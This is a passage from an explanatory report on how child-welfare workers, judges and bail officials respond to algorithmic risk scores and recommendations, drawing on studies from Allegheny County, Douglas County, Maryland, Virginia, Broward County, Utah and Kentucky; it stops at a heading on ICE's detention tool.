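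The most important revision concerns labels displayed by mistake. The 2020 comparison, 57 per cent against 66, suggests that workers overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general. But testing whether a wrong label influenced them requires comparing those reports with others that neither needed nor displayed a label. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison and found that the odds of an investigation were roughly two and a half times as high when a wrong label appeared. The p-value was 0.02, above their threshold of 0.01, and the estimate depends on only 41 reports. Investigations of these reports also appear to have led to services less often. They describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, which the 2020 version had not reported.

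### Experience made little difference to correcting errors

Many of the call workers had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether people hired later would also correct wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had screened at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers, who started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. Among reports without a displayed label, the screen-in rate was 14 or 15 percentage points higher in all three groups when the score was too low, after adjustment for the displayed score and other case details.

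Senior workers screened in more reports overall, but their decisions followed the displayed score less closely than junior workers' did. Each additional point on the display was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in senior workers' screen-in rate, compared with 1.1 percentage points for junior workers.

These figures describe an association, not the effect of changing the score. In a separate analysis of reports about Black and white children, one extra point was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points while the fault was present and 1.9 points after its repair. Workers may have come to trust the tool more, or other conditions may have changed. The association may also have strengthened because the repaired score agreed better with the history that workers were already reading.

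### The racial gap with and without workers

Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring reports, keeping the total number of investigations the same, it would have investigated 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of other reports, a gap of 15 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually screened in 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of nine points. Before the county adopted the tool, the rates were 68 and 59 per cent, also a gap of nine points. Workers therefore kept the gap narrower than automatic decisions would have, but they did not reduce it from its earlier level.

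Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, also studied the Allegheny tool and interviewed the people who used it. The two lead authors named Cheng are different people. A summary with the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and regarded a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. Workers who judge cases this way can narrow the racial gap without intending to, if the algorithm counts old records against a family and they do not.

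Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers were more willing to override the tool for one racial group than for another. The difference came from workers' use of other information. The score therefore did not determine their decisions, but it could still have influenced them. A worker who regularly disagrees with an algorithm can still be more likely to investigate when it displays an 18 instead of a 16.

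The fault also inflated scores more often for white children than for Black children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that workers screened in reports about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct.

### Middling and extreme scores

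The Allegheny studies infer workers' thinking from their decisions, whereas *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The transcripts cover 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers reviewed 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams with access to a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Caseworkers discussed the family's history and the current report, and looked at the score only after forming an initial view.

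Caseworkers paid little attention to scores in the middle. After one difficult discussion, a team found that a score of 8 only matched its own uncertainty. One caseworker described a 12 as "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless. Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but mainly when these confirmed what the team already thought. When a score conflicted with the team's view, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old events, or could not take account of an injury described in the current report. In two cases they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19.

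Some of their explanations were based on mistaken beliefs about the tool. Caseworkers often assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, although the model did not use them. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team criticise a score it agreed with.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker pointed out that they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the second, caseworkers who saw a score of 20 contacted colleagues already handling another report about the same child and proposed a single investigation of both.

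Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions. But the scores may still have influenced decisions, because the Allegheny association of 0.8 percentage points per score point falls within the study's margin of error when converted to the scale of its regression. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

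### From 9 to 11, or from 17 to 18

Suppose a county replaces its model with an equally accurate one, and a family's score rises from 9 to 11. In Douglas County, caseworkers would probably have dismissed either score. In Allegheny, if the whole association between displayed scores and decisions were causal, the two-point rise would increase the chance of an investigation by about two percentage points, or about 20 more investigations for every 1,000 such families. The true effect could be zero or somewhat larger than this, because the fault and the history that workers read for themselves both distort the association.

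Caseworkers can reasonably discount differences between scores in the middle of the range. Douglas County's tool predicted a less than 5 per cent chance of removal from home for children with scores below 9, and a 35 per cent chance for those with a score of 20. Predicted risk differed only moderately between the middle bands, so a small change in the model's estimate could move a family across several of them. Equally accurate models would probably also disagree most in these bands, so caseworkers may be least responsive to the score where it is least stable.

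A move into the top band is more likely to affect the decision, and in Allegheny a rise from 17 to 18 could also trigger the supervisor rule. The two reversals in Douglas County and the 41 wrong labels both suggest an effect, but the evidence is not conclusive, because workers in Allegheny screened in high-risk reports about equally often with and without the label. Any effect seems to come mostly from high scores and labels prompting investigations. Low scores rarely seem to have stopped an investigation that the file supported.

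### When both scores fit the file

Workers had reason to doubt many of the wrong scores caused by the Allegheny fault because the scores did not fit the family's record. For example, a family with several earlier reports might have a score of 5. If two sound models gave different scores, like Ana's 6 and 7, both would be using the correct history, so the file would give workers no such reason for doubt. We can therefore learn little from how well workers corrected the faulty scores about how they would respond to a change of model or random seed.

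Forming a view before seeing the score might protect against both problems. A Douglas County team that had already decided to screen out a report would probably accept a low score from one model and explain away a high score from the other, so its decision would be the same under either model. But the team would also explain away a high score that was a valid warning.

This protection is weakest when the team can't settle a case from the file. In the physical abuse case, the evidence fit either decision, and a score of 16 was enough to make the team reopen its discussion. If an equally accurate model had given that child a score of 12, the team might well have kept its original decision.

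### Randomised trials

The Douglas County transcripts come from a randomised trial whose results Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, access to the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but did not make them less likely to screen out low-risk ones. This pattern fits the two reversals in the transcripts and may reflect a fear of missing a child in danger.

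In another randomised trial, at an American child-welfare agency, workers with access to a risk tool were, by contrast, less likely than workers without it to investigate families it rated as high-risk, and more likely to investigate those it rated as low-risk. A higher score therefore does not necessarily lead to more investigations. The tool may still have improved the targeting of visits and reduced racial disparities.

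Both trials compared having a tool with not having one, so they cannot measure algorithmic sensitivity. An agency with two sound models could measure it by repeating the admissions experiment's design. The most useful cases would be families that one model scores at 18 or above and the other scores below 18, because the choice of model could also determine whether a supervisor has to approve a screen-out.

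## Courts: miscalculated recommendations, random numbers and risk bands

American judges often see a risk score or a recommended sentence when they set bail or pass sentence, and they are usually free to depart from it. In Virginia, defendants who scored just on the lenient side of a cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than nearly identical defendants on the other side. Yet introducing the scores did not change the overall incarceration rate for the same group of offences. A tool can change who is incarcerated without changing how many people are, so its influence is easy to miss. Nobody appears to have shown judges scores from one of two comparable models, chosen at random. The evidence comes from miscalculated recommendations, random numbers and cut-offs between risk bands, which only partly resemble a change of model.

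### Mistakes on Maryland's worksheets

Under Maryland's sentencing guidelines, court staff fill in a worksheet with the facts of a case to work out a recommended sentence, but the judge may impose a different one. As with the admissions scores, a match between recommendations and decisions is weak evidence that the recommendations influence judges, because a judge who had never seen the guidelines would still punish armed robbery more severely than shoplifting.

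Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used human error to get around this problem. They looked for Maryland circuit court cases in which the recommendation did not fit the recorded facts, and treated the mismatch as an accident unrelated to what the judge wanted. If two men commit the same robbery and have the same record, the worksheet should recommend the same sentence for both, perhaps four years. If a clerk miscalculates and the judge sees three years for one of them, the error probably caused any difference between their sentences.

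The logic can be written in a simplified form:

sentence = a + b × (correct recommendation) + c × (displayed recommendation − correct recommendation)

*c* is 0 for a judge who works entirely from the file, however closely her sentences match the guidelines, and 1 for a judge whose sentences shift by the full amount of the mistake. Researchers can also estimate *c* separately for recommendations that are too high and for those that are too low.

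Bushway and colleagues found that the recommendations directly affected sentences for drug and violent offences. For violent offences, judges seemed eager to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low, but they discounted one that was mistakenly high. This asymmetry did not appear for drug and property offences, which are simpler and more common.

This pattern suggests that judges were not simply checking the arithmetic, since they would then have rejected mistakes in both directions. A judge who already thought the guidelines too harsh for some violent offenders might accept a recommendation that was too low but ignore one that was too high. Allegheny County's call workers did the opposite, mainly correcting scores that were too low. Both groups seem to have let through the mistakes that suited their existing inclinations.

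The inference depends on the mistakes being accidental. Staff made fewer mistakes on common offences and as they completed more worksheets, so cases with mistakes were more likely to be unusual, and unusual cases may be harder to sentence anyway. Some mismatches might also have been deliberate. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer had agreed on a lenient sentence, someone might have adjusted the worksheet to fit, and the judge would appear to follow an error when she was approving a deal. That could explain judges' apparent eagerness to follow low recommendations in violent cases. But Bushway and colleagues think the mismatches look like human error.

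As in Allegheny, staff could have noticed these mistakes from the file, so judges might respond more strongly to a difference between two sound models. But later decision-makers can reduce the harm. In Maryland, the guidelines seem to have had little net effect on the time people served, because parole boards counteracted the guidelines' remaining influence.

### Numbers that lawyers knew to be random

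Judges may follow a worksheet because it is official advice. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested numbers that had no authority. They showed experienced legal professionals a sentencing demand (the sentence that one side asks for) and then asked what sentence they would impose. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants it was random, and in the third, participants threw dice to produce it. In all three, participants' sentences moved towards the number, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Expertise and experience did not reduce it.

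In a fourth study, designed to find the mechanism, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high demand than for those who had seen a low one. The number therefore seems to affect how people think about the evidence as well as the figure they give. If so, studying the file carefully after seeing a score may offer little protection, and less than forming a view beforehand, as the Douglas County caseworkers did.

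The effect can be large. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. For the same crime, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. That is more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

Later research mostly supports the basic effect. In a meta-analysis, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of anchoring in numerical legal decisions. A passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* describes the effects as somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, but similar in pattern. A counter-demand from the other side has some influence, but does not seem to reduce the effect of the first demand much.

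The average may hide differences between people. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, both the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations affected sentences, whichever came first. The data best fitted the explanation that each recommendation influenced different people. In a court that changed its model, the average response could likewise reflect a mix of judges who follow the number closely and judges who ignore it.

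Earlier research found that numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice could act as anchors. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists two close, preregistered attempts with high statistical power that failed to reproduce this finding. These failures do not count against the dice experiment, where participants knew what number they had thrown, but that experiment needs direct replications of its own.

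These experiments test something more arbitrary than a change of random seed, because a die roll is unrelated to the defendant, while both models' scores are based on the defendant's record. They suggest that telling judges about predictive multiplicity would not be enough to stop the displayed number from influencing them. But participants were not sentencing real defendants, and both the demand and the answer were lengths of time. A judge who sees a 4 on a six-point scale and decides whether to require bail cannot adjust her answer towards 4. The results therefore apply most directly to tools that recommend a length of sentence.

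### Two defendants on either side of a line

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Officials wanted to keep more low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. The guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders who scored below a cut-off.

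If one person convicted of fraud scores just below the cut-off and another just above it, their records and estimated risk are almost the same. Judges who relied only on the file or the score should give them similar sentences. A sudden jump in the incarceration rate at the cut-off would therefore be hard to explain except by the recommendation, the only thing that changes sharply there. Researchers estimate the jump using regression discontinuity, which compares many such people and allows for the gradual change in sentences as scores rise.

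The method fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off a defendant falls on. An official who knows the cut-off might leave out a point to get diversion for a sympathetic defendant, and the two groups would then differ in ways that also affect the judge. The estimate also applies only near the cut-off, so it does not measure how a judge would respond to a change between two very high scores.

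Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, applied this method to Virginia. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. For sex offenders, a score above a cut-off raised the upper end of the recommended sentence range. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were 34 per cent longer. Judges still used discretion, and fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

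Algorithmic sensitivity, the measure Lee and colleagues used in admissions, was about 0.06 at the nonviolent cut-off. If a revised tool moved 1,000 borderline defendants from just below the cut-off to just above it, about 60 more of them would go to jail or prison.

This evidence resembles a change of model more closely than dice do, but it measures the response to a recommendation rather than to a small change in a score. The prediction behind the recommendation was weak. Even when Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better instrument, its predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, although they could still sort many defendants by risk.

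### Broward County's COMPAS scores

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used. In 2018 the economist Bo Cowgill studied how judges there respond to scores just above or below the line between two risk bands. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, cite his study and two others as evidence that judges respond to recommendations more punitively when the defendant is Black than when the defendant is white. If so, an arbitrary rise in the score would harm Black defendants more, and a single average for all defendants would not show the difference.

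Cowgill, like many researchers, used data on Broward defendants collected by the news organisation ProPublica. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious error in the files that ProPublica prepared for studying reoffending within two years. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica removed these people if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. The main two-year file of 7,214 people therefore contained 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

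Barenstein does not examine whether the error affects Cowgill's results. It should not affect an analysis of judges' decisions that uses the full file of more than 10,000 people. It could distort one that uses the two-year file, because everyone in that file who was assessed after the cut-off date reoffended, and people in jail have less opportunity to reoffend. If a higher risk band led judges to jail more defendants, more people just above the line would be missing from the later part of the file, and the comparison would understate the band's effect.

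*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, used more than 10,000 court records to compare how often judges in Broward County included confinement in a sentence before and after the county introduced COMPAS. People whom COMPAS rated low-risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people rated high-risk were much more likely. Because many defendants had low scores, confinement became less common overall for both Black and white people. But it fell by less for Black people, who tended to have higher scores, so the racial gap widened.

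A general trend towards lenient or harsh sentencing cannot easily explain the result, because it would have moved the low-risk and high-risk groups in the same direction. Differences missing from the court records are a greater concern. Some of the more than 130 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire may cover facts that judges had always considered but Bahl and colleagues could not match on. People with high scores might then have been more likely to go to jail than the people they were matched with, even without COMPAS. The study also compares having a score with having none, as the child-welfare trials did.

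### Large effects on individuals, none on the total

Judges can respond to a score without changing overall sentencing, as happened in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac also compared how sentences changed after the reform for nonviolent offenders, who received risk scores, and for offenders who did not. The net effect on incarceration and sentence length was close to zero, and the estimate was precise. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and these changes cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the totals could have concluded that judges ignored the tool.

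Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the reallocation reduced reoffending, partly because judges followed the scores selectively. Young defendants tend to have high scores because youth strongly predicts crime, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges were thus least sensitive to the score where it conflicted with a principle they already held. This discretion protected some young defendants from the tool's effect, but judges also tended to be more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

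For sex offenders, the reform had the opposite of its intended effect. The only change the guidelines allowed was longer sentences for people with high scores, yet the overall incarceration rate fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency in case the person reoffended. A judge who uses a score this way may respond strongly to its value even if she learns nothing new about the defendant from it.

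### The Public Safety Assessment trials

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, gives bail judges two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new offence, along with a warning flag for violent crime. It calculates all three from the defendant's age and criminal history. Each area then applies its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation.

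*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of giving this report to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In 1,891 cases from the first year, providing the report had little overall effect on decisions.

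*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, that randomised whether the judge received the PSA for each defendant. The paper uses the trial to illustrate a new statistical method and does not highlight the overall effect on bail. But its counts imply that judges released 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and 24 per cent when they did.

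The following percentages are calculated from the two papers' published figures.

| Defendants | Released without cash bail: no PSA provided | Released without cash bail: PSA provided |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Dane County, women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Dane County, men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Utah, all | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Utah, PSA recommended release | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Utah, PSA did not recommend release | 14.7% | 15.6% |

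Imai, Shin and colleagues write that in Utah, 52.7 per cent of the cases without the PSA and 46.1 per cent of those with it received cash bail "even when the PSA recommended" release. This wording needs correcting, because the figures make sense only as shares of all cases in each group, not of the cases where the PSA recommended release. Otherwise the PSA would have recommended release far more often in one randomly chosen group than in the other.

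The Dane County result does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 4 percentage points fewer releases to 4 points more. The PSA may also have affected different people in opposite ways. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. The simple differences in the table fit this pattern, although neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

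Even a precise estimate of zero effect would not show that the judge was insensitive to the scores. The PSA might have recommended what she was going to do anyway, in which case another model's report could still have changed her mind. As in college admissions, scores can match decisions without influencing them. Decisions in Dane County were harsher for defendants with higher scores in both groups, including the one whose scores the judge never saw.

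If the judge's own choices often differed from the PSA's recommendations, mostly in one direction, always following the recommendations would have noticeably changed the release rate. The trial's small effect is therefore evidence against that kind of blanket deference, but not against a moderate response that varies from case to case.

In Utah, almost all of the increase in releases came from cases in which the PSA recommended release, so the content of the report seems to have mattered, not just its presence. However, this does not measure algorithmic sensitivity, because judges may simply have been more willing to change their minds about defendants with short criminal records.

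Two differences between the sites might explain the contrast. Judges in Utah decided from a paper file without a hearing, so they had the charges, a short police statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. In Dane County, lawyers could also tell the judge about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. This difference fits the pattern in child welfare, where staff with a full record could often find reasons to depart from a score. Utah judges were also much stricter than the PSA, which recommended release in about two-thirds of cases, so the report could change more of their decisions.

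### Showing judges how fragile a recommendation is

A judge can discount small differences between scores only if she knows they are small. Yacoby and colleagues tested whether giving judges this kind of information helps. They interviewed eight sitting judges, with an average of 16 years on the bench, from two states that use the PSA, and asked them to decide the cases of invented defendants based on real ones. After deciding, each judge saw how a single change to the defendant's record, such as one fewer conviction, would have altered the recommendation. A judge who learned that a minor change would turn "release" into "detain" might reasonably give the recommendation less weight.

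None of the judges changed a decision because of this information. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they disregarded them, explaining that their job was to judge the person in front of them. Coaching did not help. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that this is due to legal training, because lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, not if the defendant had been a different person.

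The sample is too small to generalise from, and the experiment varied the defendant's record, not the model. The judges' objection would not apply to a second model's score, because that score would describe the defendant's actual record. Showing judges scores from two models might therefore work better, but the study did not test this.

### Overriding an algorithm is not the same as improving on it

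Independence from a score is valuable only if the judge relies on something better instead. A judge who tossed a coin in every case would have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero, but her decisions would be entirely arbitrary.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail courts in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges responded to the algorithm, and release rates fell sharply where its recommendation changed from release to detain. But judges also often overrode it, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

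To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if the court had released the 70 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated this using differences in judges' release rates. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them.

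Judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not use override rates to identify the better judges.

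The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk on paper, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

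These results depend on judging bail decisions by misconduct alone. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the findings were similar under several definitions of it. But Imai, Shin and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen without intervention, not whether bail would prevent it. A judge who overrides a high score because bail would make no difference may be deciding sensibly even if the prediction was correct.

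### How judges change as they use a tool

Virginia's judges appeared to use the risk scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find the scores useful. A measurement of how sensitive judges are to a score may therefore soon be out of date.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They distinguish four effects, all measured at the same point in time. The global effect compares someone who has always had the tool with someone who has never had it. The immediate effect compares someone using the tool for the first time with someone who has never had it. The habituation effect compares a long-time user with a first-time user. The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global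 effect. The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the tool with someone who never had it.

Wang and Baiocchi define these effects in terms of what happens to the people concerned, but the same logic applies to decisions. A judge might release 70 per cent of defendants without a tool, 80 per cent when she first receives it and 74 per cent after a year of regular use. The immediate effect would be +10 points, the habituation effect −6 and the global effect +4. If she then had to decide without the tool and released 73 per cent because the tool had changed her general approach, the skilling effect would be +3.

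A trial that gives the same judge a score in some cases and not others can miss most of this effect. Late in the year, it would compare release rates of roughly 74 and 73 per cent and show an effect of about one point, although the tool had raised releases by four. The Dane County trial used this design, and the judge could have carried lessons from cases with the PSA into cases without it. Its researchers tested for this and found no evidence of it, but acknowledged that the test may have lacked the power to detect it. The Utah trial kept each defendant in the same group after later arrests, but judges still saw some cases with the PSA and others without it.

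Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. Researchers could then estimate all four effects, but less precisely, because there are far fewer judges than defendants.

Their framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a court replaces one model with another, its judges will already have learned what to expect from the old scores. A judge who regards a 4 as borderline may keep doing so even if the new model gives that score to different people. To find out how much the choice of model affects decisions, researchers would need to measure sensitivity just after the change and again once judges are used to the new scores.

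## Bail and immigration detention: the recommendation changes, the cases do not

Judges usually receive a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affects their decisions. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk ratings when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation without changing how it calculated the ratings. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial without having to pay money bail rose by about half. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped its software from recommending release, and the share of people released fell by about half. The Kentucky evidence isolates the effect of the recommendation much better, because ICE also changed its scores and its enforcement policy at around the same time.

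Officials made both changes on purpose, so neither is like the arbitrary change in scores that a new random seed can cause. The position of the cut-off between recommendations is more arbitrary.

### Kentucky's point score

Kentucky's tool estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes it as a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant received 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for an earlier failure to appear in court, 2 for having no verified local address and 1 for a previous felony conviction. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

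Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk band but did not give the number of points. The rating was therefore the same for defendants with 6 and 13 points, but quite different for one with 14.

From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands, and made no recommendation for the high band. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

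The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 per cent of cases fell in the two lower bands, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that, to match the judges' existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover scores below 4 rather than below 14. The score ranks defendants by risk but cannot determine how much risk the state should accept, so legislators could have drawn the line at 2, 4 or 14 without changing any predictions.

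### Comparing 13 points with 14

After the law took effect, defendants with 13 points were recommended for release without money bail and defendants with 14 were not, although their estimated risk was almost the same. But the label the judge heard also changed at this cutoff, from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a previous felony conviction (about 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent just below it).

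Before June 2011, nobody received a recommendation, but those other two differences already existed. Albright therefore estimated the gap in release rates at the line both before and after the law, and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. This method, called differences-in-discontinuities, removes the effect of anything that influenced the gap equally in both periods. The estimates use defendants with a range of scores on each side of the line, not only those with 13 or 14 points.

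| Where the band changes | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means judges released more of the lower-scoring defendants without money bail. At the line between moderate and high, the gap roughly doubled. Among defendants who scored 14, judges released only 16 per cent without money bail, so the increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40 per cent of that rate.

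Albright also used more than 130,000 initial bail decisions to compare all low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants over time. The share of lenient decisions in the lower bands rose by about 16 percentage points from 31 per cent, an increase of roughly half, but there was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The share rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of people in jail, so she left those offences out.

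The increase of about 50 per cent applies to low- and moderate-risk cases as a whole. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a magazine article based on an earlier version of the study, applies the figure to defendants just below the cut-off. In the April 2025 version of the study, the comparison at the cut-off gives an increase of about 40 per cent, before a further correction.

### Judges who had not been using the scores

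The correction is necessary because the law also required judges to consider the risk band, which had previously been optional. If some judges were hearing it for the first time, part of the change could be a response to the band and not to the recommendation. Albright's reasoning can be written as two equations for the gap at the line between moderate and high:

gap before = *u* × *B* + *F*

gap after = *R* + *B* + *F*

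*R* is the effect of the recommendation, *B* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and *F* is the effect of the difference in felony convictions. Before the law, judges considered the band in a share *u* of cases. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves only *R* if *u* is 1, but also part of *B* if *u* is smaller.

Albright estimated *u* from the other line, between 5 and 6 points, where the band changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards. If the gap was smaller before the law because some judges did not consider the band, then judges considered it in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9/9.9).

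With *u* at 0.80, the subtraction gives *R* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *B*. The label's effect, *B*, is at most 8.1 points, its value if felony convictions explained none of the gap before the law. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the 16 per cent starting rate.

This range is less certain than it looks because it treats the 80 per cent as exact. The 2-point difference behind that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the records from before the law cover less than three months. If judges had considered the band in only half of cases, the same equations would give a range that includes no effect of the recommendation. The calculation also assumes that judges considered the band equally often at both lines, and that those who ignored it would have responded like the others if they had considered it.

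Albright's second check does not depend on this estimate. She looked at defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points, meaning they had no earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. They made up 7 per cent of cases. A judge would know that such a person was low-risk without being told the band, so making the band compulsory should have changed little. Yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. They also rose at every other score, so it is hard to explain the law's effect by judges' greater use of the bands.

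### New information or less blame

Kentucky derived its bail recommendation entirely from the defendant's risk band. A judge who had already heard "moderate risk" therefore learned nothing more about the defendant from hearing that the law recommended release without money bail. If recommendations influenced judges only by providing information about defendants, decisions should have stayed almost the same.

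Albright favors the explanation that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could expect when a lenient decision went wrong. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but if she sets bail that a harmless defendant cannot pay, nobody finds out what that person would have done outside. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to be strict. After June 2011, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant could point out that the legislature had recommended it. This would make leniency safer for her even if her estimate of the defendant's risk had not changed, which fits the results.

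The evidence counts strongly against new information as the main explanation, but it does not prove that judges were avoiding blame, because Albright did not measure blame. Some judges may have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give even a two-word reason for rejecting it. Either response would produce the same rise, limited to the same two bands.

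*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a new risk-assessment policy in a large Texas county raised the use of nonfinancial bonds by 6.5 per cent and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5 per cent, but that neither effect lasted beyond two months. Albright's estimates are averages over the two years after Kentucky's law, so an effect that lasted only a month or two could not have produced them, although the effect in Kentucky may have weakened over that time.

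### How ICE changed its detention tool

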